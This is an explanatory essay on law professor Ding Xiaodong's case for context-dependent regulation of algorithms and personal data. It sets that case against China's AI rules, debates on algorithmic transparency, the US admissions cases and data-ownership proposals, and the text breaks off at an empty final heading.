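# Ding Xiaodong on algorithm governance and AI regulation in Chinese law

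## Ding Xiaodong and the Chinese rules he writes about

Ding Xiaodong (丁晓东) is a law professor at Renmin University of China in Beijing who writes about algorithms, personal information, data and AI regulation. He repeatedly argues that legislators should ask who uses a technology, on whom, and in what field before deciding what duties to attach to it. The Chinese term for this approach is 场景化规制 (contextual regulation), though some of his English abstracts use "scenarios-based" instead. His argument bears on how China will regulate AI, which is not yet settled. Since 2021 its regulators have issued a series of binding rules on recommendation feeds, deepfakes, chatbots and AI companions, but the general AI law that might tie these together is still in preparation.

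### Career and central claim

Ding's first degree was in electronic and communication engineering, from Sun Yat-sen University, and he later earned doctorates in law from both Peking University and Yale. By 2018 he was an associate professor at Renmin, and two of his articles from that year already apply the contextual idea to the narrower field of privacy. In *Personal Data Protection*, Ding (2018) argued that legal protection should depend on which flows of personal data are appropriate in a given context. In *个人信息私法保护的困境与出路* (roughly, "Protecting personal information through private law: difficulties and a way out"), Ding (2018) made a similar case to Chinese readers, as part of a project that the National Social Science Fund supported. He was still an associate professor when he returned to the subject in *The Dual Attributes of Personal Information and Behaviorism Regulation* (Ding,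 2020). By 2024 he was a full professor and a deputy director of Renmin's Institute for Future Rule of Law, which studies law and new technology.

That year he also translated the whole of the European Union's AI Act, as *欧盟《人工智能法》译文全文* (2024). The Act bans some uses of AI and places heavy duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Those duties fall mainly on the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses the system in its own activity. Ding's claim weighs against uniform risk grades, among other things, but some of the Act's rules also depend on context. For example, its ban on social scoring includes cases where the scoring leads to harmful treatment in a social context unrelated to the one in which the data arose. Ding translates "context" there as 场景, the same word he uses in his own term.

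*On the Legal Regulation of Algorithms* (Ding, 2022) makes the claim in its general form. Ding argues that an algorithm has no fixed legal character, since its attributes vary with who runs it, whom it affects and the field it is used in. A duty that helps in one setting can be pointless or harmful in another, so the rules should vary too.

On Ding's approach, two algorithms that the same company runs in the same food-delivery app call for different duties. One ranks restaurants for customers, and the other assigns orders to couriers and sets the time allowed for each. A customer who gets a poor ranking can keep scrolling, but a courier who gets an impossible deadline loses pay or runs a red light. If the law required an explanation of any output from either algorithm to anyone who asked, the company would spend a lot explaining restaurant rankings that few people care about, and couriers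 would get explanations but still need deadlines they could meet.

### The rules in order

Legal 500's practitioners' guide *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes three layers of Chinese rules on AI. General statutes on cybersecurity, data security and personal information form the top layer. Measures on particular technologies, most of them from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, form the second, and technical standards that fill in the detail form the third. The statutes contain little about AI specifically. A 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law added an article committing the state to support AI innovation and strengthen oversight of AI ethics and safety, but the article contains no detailed duties for companies.

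The Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), in force since November 2021, is the most important statute for Ding's subject. It requires a lawful basis, such as consent, for handling a person's information, and gives people rights to see, correct and delete it. Wang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Decision-Making in China*, treats such rules as one part of a regime for algorithmic decisions that China has built gradually across many areas of law.

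Under Article 24 of the PIPL, an organisation that makes automated decisions about people must keep the process transparent and the results fair, and it may not use those decisions to give people unreasonably different prices or terms. If it uses automated decisions to send people marketing or other information, it must also offer a version that ignores their personal characteristics, or an easy way to refuse. If a decision has a major effect on someone's rights and interests, that person may demand an explanation and may refuse a decision made by a machine alone. The same wording applies to a bank, a landlord and a shopping site. Context matters only in judging what counts as a "major effect", which the article does not define.

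The CAC regulates one application at a time. Its first measure, the provisions on algorithmic recommendation, took effect on 1 March 2022. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China’s AI Regulations*, traces the push for them to a dispute over a news app. In December 2016 Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told a business magazine that his app Toutiao, which picked stories by algorithm, did not need an editor-in-chief. The Communist Party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, replied that month that editors were even more necessary in an age of algorithms. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks.

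The provisions still show this origin. Services must be able to intervene manually in lists of top searches and hot topics, so that what they promote fits "mainstream value orientations". Beyond this core, the provisions also protect users and workers. Users may switch recommendations off, delete the tags that a service uses to profile them, and obtain an explanation when an algorithm has a major impact on their rights. The provisions ban unreasonable price discrimination and require fair pay and adequate rest for workers whose schedules are set by an algorithm. They also created a registry in which companies file basic information about any algorithm capable of swaying public opinion. Sheehan points out that the words "artificial intelligence" do not appear in the text.

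The second set of provisions, in force since 10 January 2023, covers "deep synthesis", the use of deep learning to generate or alter text, images, audio and video. Face-swapping videos had alarmed the public in 2019. Providers must put a digital watermark on everything their systems generate or edit, and a conspicuous label on anything that might mislead the public. A service that lets users edit someone's face or voice must remind them to get that person's consent.

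Generative AI makes it harder to fit a provider's duties to the setting, because a chatbot has no single application and the provider often cannot know whether a given user is writing a poem or asking about a tumour. Zhang (2026), in *Progressive AI regulation*, notes that such systems can produce risks unpredictably in many contexts at once. China's interim measures on generative AI services took effect in August 2023, in the first year of mass-market chatbots. They apply to services open to the public in China and exempt research and development not offered to the public. Providers must train on lawfully obtained data, work to prevent discriminatory or unlawful output, and handle complaints. Zhang Linghan, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, describes the official response as focusing on the service, above all its content, which leaves room to develop the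 underlying model.

Three later instruments added further requirements. Since 1 September 2025, AI-generated content has had to carry both a visible label and an identifier in the file's metadata, and platforms that distribute it must check for the identifier. Measures on ethics review, in force since March 2026, require organisations to set up internal committees to examine their AI work. Some high-risk projects, such as highly autonomous systems in safety-critical settings, may also need review by outside experts. Since July 2026, companies that offer AI companions or other services that imitate a human personality have had to tell users plainly that they are dealing with an AI and guard against emotional dependence. Draft rules on digital virtual humans are out for consultation. Legal 500 reports that in April 2026 the CAC began a national enforcement campaign against missing registrations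 and missing labels, among other things.

Zhang calls this approach "application-oriented", and it partly resembles what Ding recommends. But the CAC mostly divides the field by technique, which is a poor guide to the relationship between a service and the people it affects. News feeds and courier schedules fall under the same provisions because both use recommendation algorithms, and those provisions have separate clauses to treat readers and workers differently. The labelling rules apply in almost every field in which people publish anything. The rules on AI companions come closest to contextual regulation in Ding's sense, because they govern a particular relationship between a service and a person who may grow attached to it.

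### Where the AI law stands

China still had no comprehensive AI law in November 2026, and the government had published no official draft. But the State Council, China's cabinet, and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which passes most statutes, both address the project in their legislative plans for the year, published on 11 May 2026. Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026) quotes both plans. The cabinet's plan refers to accelerating comprehensive legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. The legislature's plan is more guarded. Under it, the bodies concerned should press on with research and drafting, and the Standing Committee will schedule deliberation as circumstances allow.

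The latest statement of intent came on 3 November from Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that Wang promised faster work on a basic, comprehensive AI law and on legislation covering the shared ingredients of AI (data, computing power and algorithms) and "key application scenarios". "Scenarios" again translates 场景, but the word is so common in Chinese policy language that its use here is not evidence of Ding's influence.

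Three days later the Standing Committee closed its session. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists what it passed, including laws on corruption, Antarctica and water, and the ratification of an agreement to found a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The list does not include an AI law. Meanwhile, legislation for single sectors has moved ahead. Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that a draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, which lawmakers took up in August, has a chapter on autonomous vehicles.

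Some Chinese scholars think this is the right order. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) excerpts an interview with two of them, Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and Dai Xin of Peking University. They argue that sector rules fit better because risks differ so much between industries, and that comprehensive laws tend to be too general. A national law should follow once courts, local legislation and pilot schemes have supplied enough experience. Ding would agree with much of this. But it leaves for later the difficult question of what a general law should contain if most duties depend on the setting, and Ding has his own proposals for that.

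### How scholars reach the drafters

People outside the leadership also shape Chinese AI rules. Sheehan describes a "policy funnel" with four layers: events in the world, Party ideology, the "world of ideas", and the bureaucracies that write the text. The third layer, which Sheehan considers often the most important, consists of academic debate, policy debate and corporate lobbying. Proposals move back and forth between the layers, and officials take what they find useful.

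The clause on couriers' schedules is Sheehan's clearest example of research influencing a rule. A 2020 magazine article that drew on Chinese labour sociologists' studies of delivery work went viral, and within a year protections for delivery workers had entered the recommendation provisions. Companies used the same channels to persuade regulators to replace the ominous word "deepfakes" with "deep synthesis". Universities have also taken part in more technical work. In 2019, the CAC wanted a committee to study recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and Zhejiang University helped run it.

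Law professors can go further and write the statute themselves. A group led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences has published a model AI law with a dedicated regulator and licences for high-risk activities. Scholars at Zhang's university have a rival draft, which puts more weight on liability. In October 2026 Caixin reported on a third, from Zhejiang University. None of these has legal force, but they give officials finished wording to borrow or reject. Other scholars make their case in journals and newspapers. Sun Xiaoxia, for instance, who directs Zhejiang University's institute for digital law, would accept a good deal of contextual regulation. But Sun (2026), in *中國人工智能立法*, holds that sorting AI by field of use is insufficient, and that a law should also include a test of whether a system's judgement is good enough for the power it has to act.

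Ding's articles and his translation of the EU Act are part of this intellectual environment. But a similarity between one of his arguments and a later rule would be weak evidence that he influenced any particular drafter. The couriers' clause can be traced to a viral article and the outcry that followed, whereas there is no such record for a law journal argument that duties should vary with context. The CAC also had its own reasons to regulate one application at a time, since its first two sets of rules grew out of controversies over a news app and over face-swapped videos.

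## Why algorithms should be regulated by context

Ding published his general argument in Chinese in 2020, as 论算法的法律规制, and in English two years later as *On the Legal Regulation of Algorithms*. He treats an algorithm as a way for people and machines to make decisions together. Such decisions are not value-neutral, so the law has reason to regulate them. He says they can threaten people's ability to get an explanation, their privacy and freedom, and their equal treatment. Lawyers usually respond with three tools. Algorithm disclosure is a duty to reveal how an automated system works, through anything from its source code to a plain summary. Data empowerment gives people rights over their data, such as consent, access and deletion, so that they can protect themselves. Anti-discrimination rules forbid systems from treating people worse because of traits such as race or sex.

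Ding would keep all three tools, but he objects to applying them in the same form to every algorithm. He thinks each tool fails for the same reason when lawyers do this, because they neglect the context, including who runs an algorithm, on whom, and in what field. He would therefore have the law determine duties case by case, with the aim of making algorithms accountable.

Two objections accept that the tools fail but reject this diagnosis. One is that disclosure fails almost everywhere, so adjusting it to the setting would achieve little. The other is that disclosure has failed only because the technology for explaining algorithms was immature. Two scholars at the China University of Political Science and Law have taken roughly these positions.

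### Whether disclosure works

Ding lists four difficulties with disclosure: it may be technically impossible, tell people nothing useful, help users game the system, or infringe intellectual property. Shen Weiwei (2019), in *算法透明原则的迷思* (roughly, "The myth of algorithmic transparency"), gives examples of gaming. Google once published the criteria behind PageRank, its early method for ranking web pages. Phishing sites and "content farms", which churn out articles to attract searches, tuned their pages to match, and users got worse results. Google then began keeping its changes secret. Disclosure could also help people evade an algorithm that picks airport passengers for extra screening, where more is at stake. But Shen thinks the code of a voting machine could safely be public, because knowing how the machine counts does not help a voter manipulate the result.

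Even where disclosure is safe, it may not inform anyone. Most judges and jurors cannot read source code. The engineers who built AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, were amateurs at the game and could not have explained each of its moves. A system that keeps learning may have changed by the time anyone inspects it, and a company can hide the important part in thousands of pages of irrelevant material. Heartbleed, a serious security flaw, went unnoticed for two years in software whose code anyone could read.

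Shen concludes that transparency is usually neither feasible nor necessary, and should play only a supporting role. He prefers ex post regulation, which holds an algorithm's operator accountable after harm occurs. His most persuasive argument is that publishing a rule does not prove that anyone followed it. For example, even if an airport's screening algorithm is public, a passenger who is stopped may still wonder whether the algorithm or an officer picked them.

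However, accountability after the fact also depends on information. A rejected borrower has to know that an algorithm was involved and have some evidence of what it did before a lawsuit is of any use. An Jincheng (2023), in *算法透明层次论* (roughly, "Levels of algorithmic transparency"), gives the example of the food-delivery company Meituan, which disclosed how it estimated delivery times and changed the method to protect its reputation after the viral 2020 article on couriers' working conditions. An thinks it would have been hard to establish legal liability for the same algorithm.

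An also disputes Shen's premises. On necessity, he argues that transparency has instrumental value when it supplies evidence or helps engineers improve a model, though other tools can sometimes do the same. It also has value of its own, because people who understand a system can adapt to it, make reasoned choices about it, and feel respected. A borrower who never learns why a bank's algorithm refused a loan does not know what to change.

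On feasibility, An argues that many models in use, such as simple decision trees, can already be understood by reading them. For the others he relies on explainable AI, a set of methods for making a model's outputs understandable. One method changes a credit-card applicant's details slightly, reruns the model, and checks whether the refusal becomes an approval. This can show the applicant what mattered without revealing the code, which weakens the objections based on both technical limits and trade secrets, but it doesn't give a full view of the model. Some other methods fit a simpler model to part of the original, and the simpler model can be wrong about a particular case.

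An would then vary how binding each duty is. Companies could decline to publish source code or to choose more readable models, provided they gave reasons. Duties that protect people's freedom and dignity would be more binding, but where they depend on explanation technology, a company could decide how much to explain after following a set procedure. He notes that Chinese regulators have wavered on how binding to make transparency. Official guidance from September 2021 and the draft provisions on recommendation algorithms both said that algorithms should be transparent, but the final provisions that December only "encouraged" services to make their ranking rules more transparent.

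An's scheme sorts duties by their purpose and technical difficulty, so a bank and a video app could owe the same duty. Ding would also ask what the people affected by the algorithm stand to lose. Those stakes matter when deciding whether to keep an algorithm secret so that people cannot game it. Qiu Yaokun (2023), in *法社会学视角下的算法规避及其规制* (roughly, "Evading algorithms and how to regulate it"), argues that most people do not try to evade algorithms, and that evasion can usefully limit the power of those who run them. If he is right, gaming is a strong reason for secrecy only where a few evaders can do great damage, as in airport screening. It is not a strong reason for secrecy in an app that sets couriers' deadlines, because a courier who learns to get more time may simply be riding more safely.

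### One scoring method in a shop and a court

The approach is easier to judge on a single technique in two settings. In the American case *State v. Loomis*, a Wisconsin court had sentenced Eric Loomis with the help of COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether an offender will commit another crime within two years. It works from the offender's personal characteristics and social background, and its developer treated the formula as a trade secret. Loomis appealed, and in 2016 the state's supreme court let the sentence stand. Now suppose that a shop uses the same kind of statistical score to predict which customers will come back without a discount. (The comparison is an illustration, not Ding's own.)

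All three of Ding's variables differ between the court and the shop. The court exercises state power over a defendant who cannot choose another court and may lose years of freedom. The shop is one business among many, and a customer who gets no voucher can buy elsewhere and has only a few yuan at stake.

The shop would probably disclose enough by telling customers that offers are personalised and letting them turn this off. If it had to publish its weights, customers would learn to abandon their baskets until a voucher arrived. In court, the defence needs the factors, weights and error rates, and a record showing that officials ran the tool as described. That record also addresses Shen's worry about rules that nobody follows. Trade secrecy is a poor reason to withhold this information, since the state can choose to buy only from suppliers that agree to disclose it.

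Data rights should also depend on context. Ding thinks people struggle to exercise the rights they have, but that overly strong rights would stop useful systems from working. A shopper could delete a purchase history with almost no harm to anyone. If defendants could delete past convictions, the court's risk score would be worthless, so a right to correct errors suits the court better. Discrimination does little harm when a shop shows men's shoes to men, but a court tool that scores men as riskier because men reoffend more often raises a hard question about fairness, even when the statistic is correct.

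### What the admissions cases taught Ding about discrimination

Ding gives three reasons why anti-discrimination rules fail when lawyers apply them mechanically. People discriminate through rules and formulas even without machines, no rule can be neutral between social groups, and social equality is hard to achieve. He had worked through much of this in *算法与歧视* (roughly, "Algorithms and discrimination"; Ding 2017), where he studies American universities' admissions policies as algorithms because, he says, they are unusually visible and judges have examined them closely.

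Ding relies mainly on two cases against the University of Michigan that the US Supreme Court decided in 2003. In *Gratz v. Bollinger*, the Court struck down an undergraduate admissions policy that gave applicants 10 points for living in Michigan, 4 for being a graduate's child, at most 5 for outstanding artistic talent, and 20 for belonging to certain minorities, which was a fifth of the total that guaranteed admission. In *Grutter v. Bollinger*, it upheld the law school's policy of reading each file as a whole and counting race as one "plus" among many, with the aim of admitting a "critical mass" of minority students. The Court accepted diversity as a legitimate aim in both cases, but held that only the law school treated applicants as individuals, so that race did not decide the outcome.

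Ding thinks the Court got the mathematics wrong. Let q stand for an applicant's other merits and w for the weight on race, so that an applicant from a favoured group scores q + w and everyone else scores q. Michigan's undergraduate formula openly set w at 20. A reader who judges whole files never writes w down, but it still exists as the extra merit that an otherwise identical applicant from outside the group would need to be rated equally. The influence of race depends on the size of w, not on whether the policy uses a formula, so a formula with a w of 2 gives race less influence than a reader whose judgements imply a w of 30.

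The argument holds for the average weight, but Ding goes too far when he treats the two methods as essentially the same. A fixed formula gives every member of a group the same bonus, but a reader can give more to a poor applicant than to a rich one of the same race, or let an extraordinary talent count for more than 5 points. Two policies with the same average w may therefore admit different people.

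His evidence about actual admissions is also uneven. He cites Chief Justice Rehnquist's dissent in *Grutter*, which showed that from 1995 to 2000 some minorities' share of the law school's offers closely followed their share of applicants. This suggests that individual review worked much like a quota. He also cites a Black student whom all eight Ivy League universities admitted in 2014 with grades that Ding found unremarkable. One student's case is very weak evidence of how much weight those universities gave to race.

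Ding argues that there is no neutral formula for equality in admissions. Conservative judges hold that equality means ignoring race, while liberal judges hold that ignoring race preserves the effects of past discrimination. Asian American applicants, who suffered discrimination in the past and often need higher scores than others now, may have a complaint under either view. Ding considers John Rawls's proposal that people choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society, but he thinks real people cannot put their identities aside. Anyone who designs an admissions algorithm therefore has to choose a conception of equality.

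Ding then defends the Court's result, though not its reasoning. He argues that individual review makes the preference for minorities less visible, so admissions look fairer to the public and the students who benefit suffer less stigma. He also makes sweeping claims that Black Americans have developed an undisciplined culture. He offers no data for these claims, and the point about stigma does not depend on them. He concludes from the American cases that algorithms should generally be open, but that secrecy can sometimes do good. His Chinese example is more convincing. Some universities identify poor students from what they spend in the canteen, so students don't have to compete in public over who is poorest. Students whom this method misses still need a way to object.

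On 29 June 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Ding's arithmetic has held up fairly well. The majority reasoned that admissions are zero-sum, so a preference for some applicants disadvantages others. Harvard lost even though it reviewed applicants individually, and the Court had treated its policy as the model for such review since the 1970s. An article in Inside Higher Ed after the ruling also analysed admissions as an algorithm. But Ding had praised the earlier doctrine as skilful judging that could hold a divided society together, and it lasted only 20 years after *Grutter*, short of the 25 that the majority in that case had hoped for. A compromise that depends on hiding the weight given to race is fragile, because opponents can get the data by suing, as they did at Harvard.

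The ruling also matters for software, because an engineer who wants to stop a model from disadvantaging Black people usually has to take race into account. Even before the ruling, Ho and Xiang's *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020) warned that the admissions cases ruled out formal numerical weights for race, whatever their purpose, and that courts might condemn race-based corrections to algorithms as "algorithmic affirmative action". Pauline Kim's *Race-Aware Algorithms* challenges the underlying assumption that correcting a bias against Black people discriminates against white people. It is also unclear whether avoiding race altogether is safe. *Diversity by Facially Neutral Means* finds that the Court's cases conflict on whether a university may choose race-neutral criteria in order to become more diverse.

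None of this binds Chinese courts, and some Chinese scholars would take the opposite approach. Mao Junxiang and Guo Min (2026), in *迈向算法正义* (roughly, "Towards algorithmic justice"), see algorithmic discrimination as a reflection of older inequalities and would use protected traits in automated decisions to correct it. Ding's analysis partly supports them, since a formula that ignores these traits is not neutral either, but it gives no reason to use the traits in every field.

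### Who should get an explanation

The PIPL gives people the same right to an explanation against every organisation. If Ding is right that algorithms should be regulated by context, who holds that right and what it contains should depend on the context.

In *算法解释权场景化配置的公私法区分与合作* (roughly, "Allocating the right to an explanation by context"), Yang Jianxun (2026) uses Jürgen Habermas's theory of the public sphere to propose how the right to an explanation should vary by context. In public settings, where protecting basic rights comes first, anyone whose basic rights a decision harms, even indirectly, may ask for an explanation. This might include residents of a neighbourhood to which an algorithm sends extra police patrols. In private settings, the law should balance efficiency against fairness, so only someone who has a specific legal relationship with the decision-maker and is greatly affected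 by the decision may ask. Platforms such as delivery apps fall in between. Yang would use the private rule to decide who may ask, but would let basic rights limit the platform's power and shape what it must explain.

Yang's division is coarser than Ding's, since a court and a public library would both count as public. But it gives judges a starting point, and it explains why a courier should get more than a passing user of the same app. Huang Weiwen (2025), in *算法信任的法律性质* (roughly, "The legal nature of trust in algorithms"), reaches a related view through different reasoning. He argues that when the law protects trust in algorithms, it should protect a relationship in which the provider has to answer to the user, rather than the user's feeling of confidence or the quality of the software. On that view, part of what the provider owes the user is an explanation that covers what the user needs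 to rely on the system.

### Predictability

Companies may object that they cannot plan if their duties depend on context. Some of the best support for this objection comes from Ding's own 2017 article. He defends the gaokao, China's national university entrance exam, even though he thinks it has many faults. He argues that American universities can use subjective judgement because the public trusts them, whereas Chinese families would suspect corruption. He cites the American judge Richard Posner, who advised developing countries to rely more on uniform rules because discretion creates openings for bribery. A regulator who sets each company's duties case by case would have the same kind of discretion that Ding did not want to give to admissions officers.

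The objection is weaker if legislators make the contextual judgement in advance. A statute could list separate duties for credit scoring and for scheduling couriers, so that each company could look up its own. Ding's approach allows this, since he expects specific rules on disclosure, data rights and discrimination to follow from his general principles. He also defends the gaokao on contextual grounds, favouring a rigid rule there because Chinese families have so little trust in universities.

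Uniform wording does not make the law especially predictable. Liu Binhua and Zhao Chenchen, who both work at a district court in Shanghai, find in *算法解释规则的司法续造与审查* (2024; roughly, "How courts should develop and review the rules on explaining algorithms") that the PIPL's right to an explanation is vague and that courts lack a settled way to review it. They propose that judges ask the same four questions in every case: whether the decision had a major effect on the person, whether the content of the explanation was lawful and reasonable, how much detail the setting called for, and what liability follows under ordinary civil law. The parties would at least know what the judge was going to ask, even if some of the answers depended on context.

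The effects of moving a system between settings are harder to predict. If the shop sells its customer scores to a lender, scores that once determined who got a voucher begin to determine who can borrow. The law then has to place the stricter duties either on the lender, which did not build the score and may not understand it, or on the shop, which may not know how the lender uses it.

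## Personal information and data: rules of conduct instead of ownership

Ding would have the law judge how people take and use information, an approach he calls conduct regulation (行为规制). When he wrote *个人信息私法保护的困境与出路*, his 2018 article on private law, many Chinese scholars held some version of the view that personal information belongs to the person it describes. On that view, a shop would need its customers' consent to sell their scores to a lender. Some scholars treated personal information as an aspect of personality, as the law treats a name or a reputation. Others treated it as property, or wanted a new right for it. Ding objected to their shared premise that a person can hold an exclusive right over information and enforce it against everyone. He later made much the same argument against companies that want to own the data they collect.

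### Why consent and lawsuits protect people poorly

An exclusive right over personal information, taken literally, would be far too broad. It would make ordinary gossip unlawful, because people talk about each other without permission and few would agree to let others discuss their bad behaviour. The right also does too little to protect people from companies, because it works through consent and hardly anyone reads what they consent to. Ding cites an American study in which 4.5% of respondents said they always read privacy notices and 14.1% said they often did. Carnegie Mellon researchers estimated that an American would need 244 hours a year to read the notice on every website they visited. Clearer notices would help a little, but even a careful reader can't foresee what several companies will do with the information once they have combined and resold it.

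Lawsuits fail for a similar reason. In Ding's example, someone shares information with a small circle, and a company obtains it in the normal course of business and partly anonymises it. A buyer then uses it to target people with marketing calls. Each step may be harmless by itself, and the person who gets the calls can't tell which company to sue.

Court records from the time fit this account. In *个人信息的司法救济* (2018; roughly, "Judicial remedies for personal information"), Chen Chen and Li Sidi, judges' assistants at a Beijing district court, studied 1,383 Beijing judgments on apps that demanded excessive permissions. They found that individuals brought few privacy suits considering how widespread the intrusion was, seldom won, and had little motive to sue. But they drew a milder conclusion than Ding. They thought private law could do better if judges helped plaintiffs choose between tort and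 breach-of-contract claims.

### Duties for whoever keeps the files

Ding's alternative starts from the "fair information practices", principles that the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare published in 1973. They bar organisations from keeping secret systems of records on people. They also require that people be able to find out what an organisation records about them and how it uses the information, stop uses they have not agreed to, and correct mistakes. Ding finds these principles in later American statutes and in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Such laws bind government agencies, schools and companies that process information systematically, and the GDPR exempts individuals' purely personal or household activities. He concludes that neither the US nor Europe ever created the right enforceable against everyone that Chinese scholars thought they were importing.

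Ding would therefore remodel private law on consumer law, which favours the weaker party. People would have rights of access and correction in particular fields, and consumer associations or prosecutors could sue on behalf of large groups whose individual losses are too small to justify a case. Under public law, regulators would require risk assessments, and organisations with sensitive or very large collections of data would have strict security duties.

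In *個人資訊權利的反思與重塑* (roughly, "Rethinking and reshaping rights in personal information"), Ding argues that individual rights should apply only where there is a lasting inequality between two parties in their command of information. A customer could therefore demand access to a bank's file, but could not demand the same of a neighbour, or of police who collected information once while enforcing the law. Excluding the police is hard to accept on its own, since one wrong police record can do more damage than years of shopping data. Ding assigns that problem to a separate body of law on privacy and law enforcement, so people's protection in these cases depends on that law.

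Some scholars think Ding gives up too much. In *捍卫权利模式* (2022; roughly, "In defence of the rights model"), Zhu Zhen, a legal theorist at Jilin University, accepts that personal information has a public side but denies that this counts against rights, because some public interests are reasons for having rights. Zhu mainly argues that a right gives its holder a claim on someone. If the state merely has a duty to protect information, nobody in particular can demand that it do so. This matters most when a regulator ignores a complaint. The two positions differ less in practice than this suggests, since Ding keeps rights of access and correction in many settings, and Zhu agrees that a statute should consist mainly of duties and prohibitions.

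The PIPL combines both models. In *论《个人信息保护法》的亮点、特色与适用* (2021; roughly, "Highlights, features and application of the PIPL"), Ding and his Renmin colleague Wang Liming praised the law's comprehensive list of individual rights and the heavier duties it places on organisations. They also called the Civil Code the law's foundation, which gives private law a larger role than Ding gave it in 2018.

Under the PIPL, a company may collect only the information it needs to provide its service. By 2023 Ding was pointing out that a company offering a discount in return for more information may therefore break the law even when the customer explicitly agrees. He would allow somewhat more collection but scrutinize later uses more closely, by treating the company as an "information fiduciary" that must handle the information carefully and in ways that benefit the person. A draft of the PIPL contained such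 a duty. The final text refers instead to good faith, which Ding considers a related idea. His proposal restricts collection less than the 1973 principles do, so it depends heavily on someone checking how companies later use the information.

### Three approaches to sharing the value of data

That proposal comes from *数据公平利用的法理反思与制度重构* (2023; roughly, "The fair use of data: rethinking the theory and rebuilding the rules"). Ding starts from the complaint that a few companies control most of the valuable data, while the individuals and small merchants who help generate it can hardly use it.

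The EU has responded by giving users rights. In 2017 the European Commission suggested an exclusive right for the "producer" of data, so that a driver would own the data from a car even if the carmaker held it. Businesses and scholars objected, and the Commission dropped the idea. Its 2022 proposal for a Data Act would instead let users obtain the data generated by their use of a product or related service, and have it sent to a third party.

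The US relies more on the market. A telecoms company there may charge customers less if they hand over more personal information, as long as it does not deceive them or treat them unfairly. Some American scholars would go further and make personal information a form of property, to give people more bargaining power.

China protects individuals through the PIPL and companies through policy and case law. In December 2022 the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued a policy document called the "Data Twenty Articles" (数据二十条). It proposes separate rights to hold data, to process and use it, and to market data products. It also proposes that the sources of data should be able to obtain or copy what they helped to generate, an idea that Ding traces to the EU. These protections can conflict when, for example, a post on the social media platform Weibo is both the user's personal information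 and part of the company's data. Weibo once added a term to its user agreement that posts could appear only on Weibo, which angered the public.

### Why Ding rejects data property rights

Ding thinks that giving users or companies property rights in data misunderstands what makes data valuable. One reason is that data gets its value from being aggregated. He cites estimates that a detailed file on an ordinary person usually sells for less than a dollar, and that basic facts such as age, sex and location sell for $0.0005 per person. At these prices, it makes no sense for people to spend time negotiating over their share, and the American firms that tried to sell information on people's behalf failed. Ding compares a pool of data to a reservoir, which can't generate electricity once it is divided into drops.

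The value of data also depends on context. Records of the health and finances of older people on a housing estate are useful to an insurer but not to most other businesses. Data therefore rarely trades like oil or gold. A buyer usually wants a service that uses the data, such as a platform showing a shop's products to likely customers, and a contract can provide for this without specifying who owns the data.

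The third reason is that data is non-rivalrous: one person's use leaves just as much for others, unlike grazing on a shared pasture. Defenders of company ownership argue that whoever does the work of collecting data should own it, as a hunter owns the animal he has shot. Ding replies that this argument works only for things that one person can have at a time. With data, it would let the first collector shut out everyone who came later. The US Supreme Court refused copyright to an unoriginal telephone directory despite the work of compiling it.

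Locking up data that already exists is wasteful because many people can use the same data at once, but businesses may not pay to collect new data if competitors can copy it the next day. Ding's scheme therefore needs effective rules against unfair copying, and he wants those rules to vary with where the data came from and whether the public can see it.

### A merchant who wants its sales data

Suppose a small shop on a large online marketplace wants its sales history before opening a second shop on a rival site. Only the marketplace can see some of this data, such as how many people looked at each product before buying. Ding would leave access to the data to the contract between the shop and the marketplace. He thinks businesses generally know what their data is worth, and that platforms have good reason to share it because well-informed merchants make a platform more attractive. Many platforms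 already give merchants their sales figures for free. If the marketplace refuses, the shop can move. Ding would apply competition law, above all antitrust law, only afterwards, for example if a dominant marketplace abuses its position.

Ding treats the shop's public listings and reviews differently, because he regards data that anyone can see on a platform as close to common property. The marketplace could block malicious scraping but could not claim to own the data, and the shop would have a right to access and use it. But if the shop had agreed not to move the data to a competitor, a marketplace without monopoly power could still sue the shop for breach of contract. On Ding's reading, the EU proposal would have made that agreement void. He thinks that goes too far between two businesses, because it raises compliance costs and could outlaw bargains that both sides wanted.

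Ding's solution does little for the small merchants whose complaint opened his article. A family shop that makes most of its sales on one marketplace can't credibly threaten to leave, even if the marketplace isn't legally dominant, and it never negotiated the standard terms it signed. The right to use public listings adds little, since the shop could already read them. A contextual rule could distinguish this shop from a multinational brand with its own lawyers, but Ding classes both as commercial users. Under any of these approaches, the buyers' names and addresses in the sales history remain subject to the PIPL.

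### What individuals can take with them

Ding is more generous to individuals, because they can't bargain with a platform. The PIPL gives them a right to data portability, which lets them have their information moved to another service under conditions the CAC sets. On platforms where the data is publicly visible, Ding would let a user move it even in breach of the user agreement, without owing the platform anything. The user could also require the receiving platform to accept it.

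He defends this right by arguing that access to such data costs the platform almost nothing extra. This argument applies well to a user's public posts, but less well to a viewing history that a video service has combined with its own predictions. Ding doubts that data from deep inside one company's systems is much use to others. If it were, he argues, companies would already be sharing it through technical interfaces. But a company may also refuse to share data because it would be very useful to a rival.

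Portability does not change how companies use the pooled data of millions of people. Ding considers letting users vote on that use, but when Facebook tried this in 2012, it received a little over 500,000 votes from more than a billion users. He prefers to include professionals who represent users' interests among a company's decision-makers. Another option is a public trust, in which the company may trade the data but the state owns it and has the final say over its management. This is a strange proposal from Ding, who doubts that ownership helps. In his own example, New York requires Uber and Lyft to give the city their trip times and routes, which it can use to plan traffic whether or not anyone owns them.

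### The case for ownership

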